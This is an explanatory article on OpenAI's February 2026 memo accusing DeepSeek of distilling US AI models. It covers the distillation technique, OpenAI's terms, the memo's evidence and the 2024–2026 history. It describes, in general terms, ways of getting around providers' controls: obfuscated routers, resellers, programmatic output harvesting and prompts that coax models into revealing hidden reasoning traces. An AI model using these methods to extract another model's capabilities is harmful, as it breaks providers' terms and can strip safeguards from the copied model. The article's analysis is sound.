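# OpenAI's February 2026 Memo Accusing DeepSeek of Distilling US AI Models

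## What is distillation, and who is involved in this dispute?

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, sent a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives about DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using increasingly sophisticated methods to extract results from leading US models to train its own next generation of models, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). This technique, called distillation, involves training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

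Distillation is an ordinary method that predates ChatGPT by several years, and OpenAI has offered its customers tools for it. The dispute is over whose model served as the teacher and on what terms.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, a 2015 paper by the Google researchers Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. At the time, the most accurate system was often a very large neural network, or the averaged predictions of many networks, which was too slow and costly to offer to large numbers of users. The researchers wanted a small network to match the large system's accuracy. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already shown that this kind of compression could work, and the Google researchers generalised it.

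Their method relies on something that a classifier produces as a by-product. Given a picture, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible label. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{\exp(v_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j/T)}$$

Here $v_i$ is the teacher's score for label $i$, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so unlikely labels get a larger share.

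Hinton and his co-authors use the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good network gives it a very small chance of being a garbage truck, and a much smaller one of being a carrot. With invented scores of 6, 3 and 0, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Label | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 6 | 95.0% | 66.5% |
| Garbage truck | 3 | 4.7% | 24.5% |
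| Carrot | 0 | 0.2% | 9.0% |

A human label for this picture would be just "BMW". The teacher's probabilities also show that a BMW resembles a garbage truck more than a carrot, and rankings like this contain much of what a network has learned about the world. At temperature 1, the probabilities of the wrong answers are often too small to affect training much, but raising the temperature to 3 makes them large enough to have a substantial effect.

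The student has its own scores, and hence its own probabilities $q_i$. Training adjusts it to make the following loss as small as possible, where $y$ is the correct label and $\lambda$ a weight between 0 and 1:

$$L = \lambda\, T^2 \left(-\sum_i p_i(T)\log q_i(T)\right) + (1-\lambda)\left(-\log q_y(1)\right)$$

The first bracket measures how far the student's softened probabilities are from the teacher's. The second is the ordinary penalty for giving the correct label too little probability. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results by giving the second bracket considerably less weight. Raising the temperature shrinks the corrections from the first bracket in proportion to $1/T^2$, so the formula multiplies that bracket by $T^2$ to keep the two parts in balance.

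Two student models could both give "BMW" a probability of 95%, but one ranks the wrong answers as the teacher does, while the other swaps the garbage truck and the carrot. The ordinary penalty is 0.05 for both, so the human label alone can't be used to distinguish them. At temperature 3, the first bracket is 0.83 for the student that matches the teacher's ranking and 0.99 for the other, so training can correct the second student's ranking.

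In the original experiments, a large network made 67 errors on the test images from a standard set of handwritten digits, while a smaller one trained the usual way made 146. When the researchers also trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, its errors fell to 74. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images, so its only information about 3s came from the small probabilities the large network gave that digit on images of other digits. After they adjusted one internal setting, the smaller network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test images. They tuned that setting on the same test images, which favoured the result. The method also worked on speech recognition, where a single distilled model kept more than 80% of the improvement in accuracy that came from combining ten models.

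### Learning from text alone

A language model is also a classifier, in a sense. At each step it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Whoever runs the model can see all the probabilities. A customer normally reaches the model through an API, the interface through which software sends it requests and receives its answers. If the API returns only text, the customer sees which token the model drew but nothing about the alternatives. The customer also cannot soften the distribution, because that requires the raw scores.

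An outsider therefore has to use a simpler form of distillation. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, a teaching text on how developers refine language models, sets it beside the 2015 version: the developer sends a strong model a large number of prompts, pairs each prompt with the answer that comes back, and fine-tunes a smaller model on the pairs with standard supervised learning. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the loss is

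$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This is the same next-token loss that developers use for any other text, whether a person or a machine wrote it. It trains the student to give high probability to each token the teacher generated, given everything before it.

The two forms are closely related. Suppose the teacher in the BMW example could output only one label at a time, drawn according to its probabilities at temperature 1. Over 1,000 draws, it would output the BMW about 950 times, the garbage truck about 47 times and the carrot two or three times. With enough draws, training on these labels becomes equivalent to training on the probabilities. Text-only distillation is in this sense a noisy estimate of the original method, and the outsider pays for every sample. The length of the samples makes up for the noise. A language model's answer to a hard mathematics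 problem may run to thousands of tokens, each an example of what a competent solver writes next.

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, described to senators in April 2026 how the meaning of distillation had changed. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she said it now commonly means prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another. She distinguished this from stealing a model outright, which requires obtaining its weights, the file of learned numbers that make it work. For today's leading models, that file is probably several terabytes. Distillation doesn't involve obtaining the weights. It can speed up or replace some of the steps in building a different model, but the developer still has to do the rest.

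### Where a teacher's output enters training

Those steps fall into two phases. In pre-training, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, including much of the public internet. Post-training then refines the model. One part is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate chosen example answers. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards attempts that pass a check or that another model rates as good. A model that has already learned from good examples solves more of the problems in reinforcement learning, so it has more successes to learn from.

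A teacher's output can help at several of these points. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, favours stronger measures against adversarial distillation. Its 2026 paper *Adversarial Distillation* sorts the uses of a teacher's output into four categories.

The most familiar example is synthetic training data. Good text on the internet is finite, so developers have models write more, such as questions with answers, programming tasks, and imagined scenarios. They commonly use their own models for this, but a stronger outside model will produce better material. Developers also choose the prompts, so they can target a particular skill.

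Reasoning traces are especially valuable for distillation. A trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, so a student model trained on traces learns from the reasoning as well as the answer. Many US developers hide their models' traces for this reason, although CNAS notes that carefully written prompts can still get some systems to reveal them.

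A teacher model can also clean data. The developer uses the stronger model to check an existing training set for duplicates, errors and solutions with a subtle flaw in the middle. The model returns judgments about which examples to keep.

The fourth use is grading during reinforcement learning. The student writes an answer, the teacher scores it, and the score becomes the reward. Simple arithmetic needs only a weak grader, or none at all. CNAS's example of a hard task is converting an entire codebase into a different programming language while keeping every interconnected feature intact. Only a very capable model can judge whether such an attempt has succeeded, so access to one matters most on the hardest tasks.

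When the teacher is used for cleaning or grading, the student does not have to imitate any sentence the teacher wrote. The next-token loss above does not describe these uses, and some researchers would hesitate to call them distillation. Both still fit the broad definition, because a verdict or a score is an output and the student's training depends on it.

### A routine method and the rules attached to it

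AI companies routinely distil their own models. Toner told the senators that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. The German image-generation company Black Forest Labs has done the same with its premium model, and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3. Academics also regularly distil commercial models for research. According to Toner, the field largely regards this as legitimate, provided they are not building a commercial rival to the original model.

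In October 2024, OpenAI turned distillation into a product with *Model Distillation in the API*, which let developers store answers from everyday use of a large model such as GPT-4o, filter them, fine-tune the smaller GPT-4o mini on them, and test whether the small model matched the large one on a given task. Technically, this is the complete text-only distillation procedure. OpenAI is now winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users, according to its developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for the testing component.

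In the 2024 product, both teacher and student belonged to OpenAI. The accusers use the term "adversarial distillation", which generally means distilling a provider's model without its permission, usually by getting around its access rules. CNAS's narrower definition also requires the resulting model to be for a foreign adversary or an entity under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. That would exclude an American start-up that secretly trained a rival model on ChatGPT's answers, although the start-up would be breaking the same contract with OpenAI.

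OpenAI's Services Agreement, the contract for businesses and API customers, forbids them to use output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products (section 3.3 in the version dated 1 May 2025). It makes two exceptions. Customers may use output to build models that mainly sort or classify data, as long as they do not distribute or sell the models, and to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through OpenAI's service. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individuals who use ChatGPT, contain the same ban on competing models and also prohibit extracting output automatically or by program.

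Under both contracts, the customer owns the output, as between the two parties and as far as the law allows. OpenAI's objection therefore rests on the customer's promise not to use the output in one particular way, rather than on ownership of the text. Whether breaking that promise is also unlawful in any other sense is a separate legal question.

The other rule bars customers from using the services, or offering them to others, outside a published list of places. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* includes Singapore and Taiwan but not mainland China or Hong Kong, and users who connect from unlisted places risk being blocked or suspended. In June 2024, OpenAI said it would take further measures from 9 July to block API traffic from unsupported countries, as reported in Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024). OpenAI also prohibits customers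 from reselling access to their accounts and from trading API keys, the credentials that software uses to connect. Those clauses apply to middlemen who might pass requests along for someone in China.

The geographical clause in the Services Agreement applies based on the user's location. Read literally, it would not stop an engineer from a Chinese AI company from opening an account while in Singapore. The ban on building competing models would still apply to that engineer, regardless of location.

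### DeepSeek and the Select Committee

DeepSeek is an AI developer in Hangzhou, China, and its parent company is High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund. Neither immediately responded to Reuters' questions about the memo, according to the version of the story in The News International. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Other developers can therefore distil from DeepSeek's models without asking anyone for access.

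Two DeepSeek models come up repeatedly in this dispute. V3, a general-purpose language model, appeared in December 2024. R1 followed in January 2025 and, as Fortune (2025) explained, is an enhanced V3 that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning to improve at mathematics, logic and reasoning. R1 writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Very few models of that kind existed at the time. The best known was OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024 and in full that December, so DeepSeek had a comparable product within weeks of the full release. R1 unsettled stock markets and made DeepSeek a subject of concern in Washington.

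The memo went to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, a bipartisan committee on strategic competition between the United States and that party. Its chairman is John Moolenaar, a Republican from Michigan. The committee holds hearings, investigates and recommends policy, but it cannot advance legislation, so a bill on distillation would have to go through another committee. It had settled its view of AI well before OpenAI wrote to it. At a June 2025 hearing, Moolenaar likened AI to the space race and asked whether free nations or authoritarian regimes would lead it (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). On 28 January 2026, fifteen days before the memo, he wrote to the Commerce Secretary about the American chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with DeepSeek and what they meant for national security (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026).

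## What did OpenAI tell the House committee?

OpenAI's memo, titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", accused DeepSeek and also argued for expanding American data centres and power supply. The source for this title is *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), testimony to the Select Committee two months later that cited the memo five times. Yusuf Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank.

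Most of what the public knows about the memo comes from reporters who saw a copy on the day OpenAI sent it. They mixed OpenAI's statements with their own explanations, which makes the two easy to confuse. Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters explained distillation as having an established model evaluate the quality of a newer model's answers. *OpenAI alleges DeepSeek copied its AI models, raises concerns with US lawmakers*, published by the Indian trade publication The Mainstream, attributes nearly the same explanation to OpenAI. That explanation describes grading, which is only one use of a teacher model, whereas OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek's employees had collected outputs.

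### What OpenAI observed and what it inferred

In its most concrete claim, OpenAI wrote that it had "observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing methods to circumvent OpenAI's access restrictions", according to Seetharaman and Arámburo. It said the users reached its models through "obfuscated third-party routers" and other ways of hiding their origin. A third-party router passes requests on to models that other companies run, so the provider sees the router and not the user.

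OpenAI is well placed to notice this kind of activity because it holds its own account records. It's less clear how it linked these accounts to DeepSeek employees, and the claim depends heavily on that link. A DeepSeek email address would be good evidence, much stronger than a familiar style of prompt. If the router had hidden its users perfectly, OpenAI would have had little idea who they were, so either the disguise failed or the company had some other clue.

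Even if OpenAI identified the users correctly, they may not have been distilling. OpenAI offers no service in Hangzhou, so an engineer there would have to disguise where a request came from even to get help with a spreadsheet.

OpenAI's next claim used a stronger verb and mentioned distillation. It wrote that it "also know[s]" that DeepSeek employees developed code to access US models and "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways". APIs exist for programmatic access, so whether it is suspicious depends on its purpose. AI developers also have reason to send thousands of automated prompts to a competitor's model to compare it with their own on benchmarks. OpenAI may have had good grounds for ruling this out, since a collection of long worked solutions to new problems would look quite different from a benchmark run. But neither Reuters nor Bloomberg reported what the grounds were,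 or how OpenAI knew about code written at another company. The sentence also refers to "U.S. AI models" in general, so it doesn't establish how much of the collecting involved OpenAI's models.

OpenAI worded some other claims more cautiously. According to The Mainstream, it wrote that it "believe[s]" DeepSeek also uses routers to reach other US labs' models. This caution is appropriate because OpenAI doesn't hold those labs' records. OpenAI also reported usage patterns from "several major Chinese LLM providers" (developers of large language models) and some university laboratories. It said these patterns were "consistent with" creating competitor models through distillation and would be "highly beneficial" for doing so.

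Activity "consistent with" distillation is weak evidence of it, because other uses can look the same. A burst of difficult mathematics questions, for example, could also come from a study of how well models do mathematics. The claim is weakest for the university laboratories, because the field widely accepts distillation for academic research.

OpenAI's broadest accusation was that DeepSeek was engaged in "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on capabilities that OpenAI and other US labs had developed. This conclusion is drawn from the other claims, and it is true only if the outputs went into DeepSeek's training and improved its models. OpenAI can't see inside that training. If employees did write code to collect outputs for distillation, it's reasonable to infer that DeepSeek used at least some of those outputs, but it's much harder to infer how much it gained.

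### The next model or an existing one?

Bloomberg and Reuters gave different impressions of which DeepSeek models were at issue. Bloomberg, in a story carried by the Taipei Times, described DeepSeek as extracting results to train the next generation of R1. Reuters wrote in headlines that DeepSeek "trained its AI" this way, which suggests a finished model, perhaps one already in use.

OpenAI's own sentences fit Bloomberg's version better, though not completely. According to The Mainstream, OpenAI told the committee that it was writing ahead of an expected DeepSeek release and offered an "updated assessment of its evolving distillation tactics". It described the efforts as "ongoing". These statements point to current activity and a future model, but in the sentences that Reuters, Bloomberg and The Mainstream quoted, OpenAI doesn't say that the forthcoming model had learned from ChatGPT. Readers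 will naturally connect an expected release with current distillation when both appear in the same sentence, and Bloomberg's reporters may have done so too.

The headlines are harder to support. OpenAI had previously given the committee information relevant to an existing model, for the committee's April 2025 report on DeepSeek. CyberScoop reported that an unnamed OpenAI executive described the extraction of "reasoning outputs", which "can be used" to develop reasoning abilities more cheaply. In the remarks quoted from 2025 and 2026, OpenAI does not identify any particular DeepSeek model as having been built with OpenAI's outputs.

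On the narrowest reading, OpenAI's 2026 memo accuses people at DeepSeek of disguising their access to US models and collecting outputs to train on. This is still a serious accusation, because it would mean that DeepSeek's employees knew about the restrictions and deliberately worked around them.

### Pipelines and resellers

OpenAI named DeepSeek but described a wider practice. Based on activity on its own platform, it attributed distillation largely to China and occasionally to Russia, in Bloomberg's paraphrase. Google's threat intelligence group, however, reported the same day that it had seen frequent extraction attempts from "private sector entities all over the world", according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), and it named no particular group.

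Both companies could be right, since they run different services and may count different things. OpenAI's geographical ban also gives it a reason to investigate Chinese traffic. Without counts by country, readers can't tell how large a share "largely" represents.

OpenAI also said the methods had changed. Its 2025 statement to the committee was about copying reasoning, while the memo described "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", a phrase that Mahmood quoted. He told the committee that, according to OpenAI, the people responsible no longer just collected training data but also used its models to filter data and simulate human feedback. In simulated feedback, the teacher model grades the student's answers in place of human raters.

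This change matters because hiding a model's reasoning traces would do little to prevent it. A developer who wants the teacher model to score an answer or judge whether an example is worth keeping doesn't need to see its reasoning. Such requests are also hard to distinguish from ordinary use, because many legitimate customers ask a strong model to check a dataset or rate a customer-service bot's answers.

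OpenAI also pointed to networks of "unauthorized resellers of OpenAI's services", which Bloomberg described as another way around the company's controls. OpenAI said it proactively removes users who appear to be distilling its models to build rivals. But it reported "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defences, and the distillation had continued despite its attempts to crack down.

In the same document, OpenAI acknowledged that distillation has legitimate uses. It wrote that it does not allow anyone to use its outputs to create "imitation frontier AI models that replicate our capabilities", as quoted by The Deep View. The ban in its contracts is broader, covering competing models whether or not they are near the frontier.

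### Safeguards, censorship and electricity

OpenAI also said in the memo that the original model's safeguards are often lost when a developer copies its capabilities through distillation, which makes misuse easier in areas such as biology and chemistry. It wrote that Chinese language models were "actively cutting corners when it comes to safely training and deploying new models", according to Seetharaman and Arámburo.

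The first complaint is about what distillation does to a model, and the second is about how carefully Chinese developers work. They are separate issues because a developer could release an unsafe model without distilling anything, or distil a model and then add its own safeguards.

OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek's chatbot had censored results on subjects that the Chinese government considers controversial, such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre. This claim belongs to the memo's other theme, the contrast between "democratic" and "autocratic" AI. It has little to do with distillation, and DeepSeek is unlikely to have copied this behaviour from ChatGPT. OpenAI said it wanted a level playing field on which China could not advance autocratic AI by "appropriating and repackaging American innovation".

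The passage on electricity and chips has even less to do with the accusation. OpenAI wrote that "Infrastructure is destiny" and that chip development, power generation, transmission and data-centre capacity will determine which countries can train and run the most advanced systems. It then described Stargate, its programme to build 10 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States by 2029. OpenAI said it was more than halfway to that goal after one year, but did not specify in that sentence whether it was counting sites in operation or planned sites.

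OpenAI has made this case at greater length in *Seizing the AI opportunity*, where it warned of an "electron gap" with China, which added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51. The company proposed that the government and industry work together to build 100 gigawatts a year.

The two subjects can be connected. If computing power decides who leads in AI, a developer that can learn from a competitor's finished model gets some of the benefit of computing power it doesn't have, and distillation would be a gap in an otherwise sound American strategy. This argument is coherent, but it requires distillation to replace a good deal of computing power, and the claims about accounts and code don't establish that.

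Bloomberg's coverage of the memo also included background on chips that it did not attribute to OpenAI. It reported that President Trump had moved in late 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China. A fuller version of the story, in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, added that records obtained by the Select Committee showed Nvidia helping DeepSeek improve R1.

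On distillation, OpenAI recommended that the government work with industry to establish "norms and best practices on distillation defenses", as Mahmood quoted it. Its larger recommendation was continued investment in American AI and the worldwide adoption of "responsibly developed, democratic AI", which it called the best way to hold off China's progress.

### Details missing from the accusation

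Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg reported any figure from the memo for the number of DeepSeek accounts or the requests they sent. Mahmood used Anthropic's figures to show the committee how large the problem had become, though he would have had good reason to quote OpenAI's if the memo had included any. Eleven days after the memo, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to three Chinese companies including DeepSeek. Toner called Anthropic's report the most detailed of those from the three leading US developers.

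A count of the requests would have helped settle what the accounts were for. A few thousand could be a benchmark comparison or a small set of training examples, but several million would be very hard to explain as anything other than data collection.

The accounts of the memo also lack dates for the activity, so it's impossible to tell which DeepSeek models could have been trained on the outputs. Outputs collected in the autumn of 2025, for example, couldn't have been used to train R1, which was released in January 2025, but they could have been used to train its successor.

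The reporters also didn't identify the OpenAI models that DeepSeek's employees allegedly used. The only recent OpenAI model named in the quoted passages is GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI mentioned only to report how quickly customers were adopting it. Knowing which model was allegedly distilled would help outsiders test the claim, because they could look for its characteristic wording in the output of DeepSeek's models. They would also need to know which DeepSeek model to examine, and OpenAI's quoted claims don't link the activity to a specific one.

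It is sensible to withhold some of this, because a provider that explains exactly how it recognised an account helps others avoid detection. OpenAI may also have briefed committee staff more fully in private. But a provider can publish totals without revealing its methods, and Anthropic has published both numbers and company names.

### An expected release and a commercial rival

OpenAI said it wrote when it did because DeepSeek was expected to release a new, more powerful model around the Lunar New Year, which fell on 17 February, five days after the memo. OpenAI had already raised the prospect of another "seismic shock" from China in a January blog post, shortly before R1's first anniversary, according to The Star's *OpenAI expects another ‘seismic shock’ from China* (2026).

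DeepSeek was behind schedule by then. It had released only minor upgrades since R1, while competitors in the US and China kept releasing new models. According to Bloomberg's reporting in the Deccan Chronicle, DeepSeek was developing a model built to act as an agent and had hoped to release it in late 2025.

The timing was useful to OpenAI, whatever its intent. If DeepSeek surprised investors and politicians again, as it had with R1, the committee would already have an explanation that reflected well on OpenAI. The timing could also be innocent, because a company probably collects much of its data in the months before it finishes a model, which would give a provider more to report.

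DeepSeek didn't release the model on schedule, and journalists were still waiting for it after Anthropic had joined OpenAI and Google in complaining about distillation. In *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*, a journalist writing for The Decoder took the complaints as a sign that DeepSeek was about to deliver strong results at very low prices.

OpenAI also had money at stake. Bloomberg noted that DeepSeek and many other Chinese developers charge no monthly subscription, while OpenAI and Anthropic have invested billions of dollars and need customers to pay for their best services. Chinese models were also becoming more widely used in the United States. The Deep View reported that users had downloaded DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models hundreds of millions of times, and that some Silicon Valley companies were building products on them.

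OpenAI told the committee in the memo that adoption of GPT-5.3-Codex, its latest coding model, had risen 60% in a week and that adoption of ChatGPT was growing by about 10% a month. These figures are relevant to a warning about foreign misuse because OpenAI was also arguing that the spread of American AI is itself a defence against China. That argument is convenient for OpenAI because it implies that the company's sales serve the national interest.

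OpenAI had asked the government to act against this competitor before. In an earlier letter, it compared DeepSeek with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and warned that the Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek*.

People can accept OpenAI's accusation and still distrust what might follow from it. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said in 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that by July 2026 he was among the critics warning that scrutiny of open-weight models could amount to regulatory capture. They meant that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. OpenAI, which has also released an open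 model, told Axios that it sees open source as part of "democratizing access" within a national framework, but it has not spelled out that framework.

OpenAI's stake in the matter is a good reason to want to see the records that could prove its claims, especially since the same memo asks for public support. That stake doesn't show that the claims are false, and the company that loses most from distillation is also the one that holds those records.

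### First reactions

John Moolenaar, the Select Committee's chairman, responded the same day. "This is part of the CCP's playbook: steal, copy, and kill," he said, referring to the Chinese Communist Party. He added that Chinese companies would keep exploiting American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek", according to the Taipei Times.

Moolenaar went beyond OpenAI's claims about accounts and code in two ways. He attributed the conduct to the ruling party's strategy, though OpenAI had written about a company's employees. He also treated it as settled that DeepSeek had built its existing models from OpenAI's. His committee had concluded in 2025 that this was highly likely, so he was repeating its view rather than drawing a new conclusion from the memo.

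The next day Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, went further in FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). He also wrote that OpenAI had "publicly released" the memo. Reuters and Bloomberg had described it as a document they had seen, and the copy that Toner cited in April was on a Bloomberg server. Several claims grew stronger as people repeated them:

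| What reporters quoted or paraphrased from OpenAI | Later version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek is trying to "free-ride" on US capabilities | FDD: DeepSeek stole OpenAI's intellectual property | An accusation of unfairness became one of theft |
| Networks of unauthorised resellers exist | FDD: DeepSeek relied on the resellers | The networks acquired a named customer |
| Distilled models often lack safeguards in biology and chemistry | FDD: there may have been efforts to override ChatGPT's own safeguards on such weapons | A weakness in the copy became an attack on the original |
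| Some usage is "consistent with" distillation | Mahmood: the behaviour is consistent with "illegal" distillation | A legal judgment appeared |

Some of the stronger versions may be right, since Reuters and Bloomberg quoted only parts of the memo and Burnham may have relied on other parts. But these versions aren't further evidence, because they all go back to the same OpenAI document. The same caution applies to the legal and policy journal Just Security, which later published the judgement that the February 2026 disclosures documented distillation "at an industrial scale". Anthropic's numbers could support that description, but the quoted parts of OpenAI's memo could not, because they contain no numbers.

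DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately answer reporters' questions. OpenAI declined to comment on its own memo, according to the Deccan Chronicle. DeepSeek's failure to reply that day is weak evidence of anything, but it meant that the first reports contained neither a denial nor an innocent explanation of the accounts.

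## How did suspicion of DeepSeek grow between 2024 and the memo?

OpenAI had suspected DeepSeek for more than a year when it sent the memo. The suspicion began with unusual traffic on OpenAI's API a few months before R1 made DeepSeek famous.

### A sighting in autumn 2024

The earliest reported evidence comes from Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025). In the autumn of 2024, Microsoft security researchers saw people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek taking a large amount of data through OpenAI's API. Microsoft, which was OpenAI's technology partner and largest investor, notified OpenAI. Bloomberg's sources asked not to be named because the matter was confidential, and Microsoft declined to comment.

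This account is second-hand, since unnamed people told reporters that Microsoft's researchers believed the users might be linked to DeepSeek. The story doesn't include the amount of data or an explanation of the link. "Linked" could mean an engineer on DeepSeek's payroll or a contractor who prepared training data for several Chinese companies.

Bloomberg wrote that the users were "exfiltrating" data, a word security researchers normally use for secretly removing files from someone else's system. An API sends its output to whoever pays for it, so the users didn't need to break in. Bloomberg's sources said the activity could violate OpenAI's terms of service or indicate that the group had acted to get around OpenAI's limits on how much data it could obtain. Getting around the limits would look worse, because a legitimate customer can ask for a higher limit.

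OpenAI and Microsoft investigated the accounts and blocked them, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*. The companies thought the activity was serious enough to stop, but they may not have identified the people behind it, since a provider can block an account for suspicious behaviour without knowing who employs its owner.

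Data taken in the autumn could have been used to train V3, released in December, or R1, released in January. But Bloomberg didn't report which OpenAI model the users had queried. This matters especially for R1 because OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought, so a customer would normally have received only the final answer. Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, pointed out that o1's answers were laid out in steps, which could have been enough to help train a competing reasoning model.

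Rumours of distillation began with V3, and outsiders who tried DeepSeek's model noticed that it tended to call itself ChatGPT or refer to OpenAI's policies. An expert quoted by the Associated Press thought the most likely reason was that DeepSeek had trained it on millions of conversations with ChatGPT. But by then the web also contained a lot of text from ChatGPT, so the model could have picked up the habit without anyone at DeepSeek using an OpenAI account.

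### The week R1 shook the markets

DeepSeek said that R1 equalled or beat leading US products on a range of benchmarks and had cost a fraction as much to build. On 27 January 2025, investors sold shares in companies tied to AI, erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of that, though its shares rose almost 9% the next day.

Investors worried that developers would need fewer of Nvidia's advanced chips if they could build good models cheaply. If DeepSeek had used distillation, R1 may have been cheap because OpenAI had already paid for part of the work. Whether or not this was correct, it was a more comforting explanation for American AI companies and their shareholders. AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025) noted at the time that the suspicion could change how people understood the crash.

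OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at first praised R1. Late that Monday he called it "impressive", particularly for its price, and said it was "invigorating" to have a new competitor, according to The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI*. He also said OpenAI would bring forward some releases. Microsoft had already told OpenAI about the autumn activity. Altman didn't mention it, but that isn't strong evidence of anything, since a company has good reasons not to discuss an open investigation in a social media post.

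On Tuesday, David Sacks, President Trump's recently appointed AI and crypto czar, became the first senior official to accuse DeepSeek publicly. He told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models. He predicted that leading AI companies would take steps to prevent distillation over the next few months, and that this would slow down "some of these copycat models".

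Sacks didn't describe the evidence or say who had shown it to him. If it came from OpenAI, which held the account records, his remark added a government official's confidence to the accusation but no new information. He was more cautious about theft than about distillation, saying only that "it is possible" that DeepSeek had stolen intellectual property, according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025). He also gave DeepSeek some credit for its engineering, telling Fox News that it was "squeezing more juice" out of older chips, according to the Taipei Times.

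### What OpenAI said in public

OpenAI's statements on Wednesday 29 January were weaker than Sacks's. In one, it said that Chinese companies "and others" were constantly trying to distil leading US models, but it didn't mention DeepSeek. In another, it said it was "aware of and reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and would "share information as we know more". The company was still investigating and stated no conclusion about R1.

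OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen "some evidence" of distillation and that it suspected DeepSeek. It was fairly confident that someone had distilled its models, but less sure who had done it. This distinction is missing from headlines such as Report.az's *OpenAI says it has evidence China’s DeepSeek used its model* (2025) and Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025). The Guardian first published its story under a headline about Chinese firms in general, but about three hours later changed it to *OpenAI ‘reviewing’ allegations that its AI models were used to make DeepSeek* (2025), which is close to what OpenAI had said.

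When Nolan asked about the evidence, OpenAI declined to give details but said it had worked with Microsoft to identify distillation attempts and had revoked the accounts responsible. Nolan added that without access to DeepSeek's internal data, OpenAI might struggle to prove exactly what DeepSeek had done. Some commentary, such as the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI accuses China of stealing its content* (2025), focused more on the irony that authors and newspapers were suing OpenAI for training on their work without permission.

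Shortly after R1's launch, OpenAI said that DeepSeek "may" have partly trained the model on ChatGPT, and Microsoft declined to comment. In February 2026, FDD overstated both responses, writing that the two companies had claimed DeepSeek did so.

### The Select Committee's April 2025 report

Congress took up the question within weeks. By early April 2025, the House Science Committee was reviewing claims that DeepSeek had used American resources to make its gains, according to The Washington Times (2025). The Select Committee reached a conclusion first, in a report that Moolenaar and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, released on 16 April. *DeepSeek Unmasked* also covered the app's censorship and handling of user data, and DeepSeek's supply of Nvidia chips.

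The House Select Committee on the CCP described DeepSeek's alleged distillation differently in different parts of its report. The executive summary said it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had built its model through "unlawful" distillation, and accused the company of stealing from the best American models. The body of the report, under the heading "Potential Unauthorized Distillation", kept "highly likely" but described the offence as violating US companies' terms of service. The only rules the committee cited in that section were OpenAI's own terms, though the summary gives the impression that it had found a crime.

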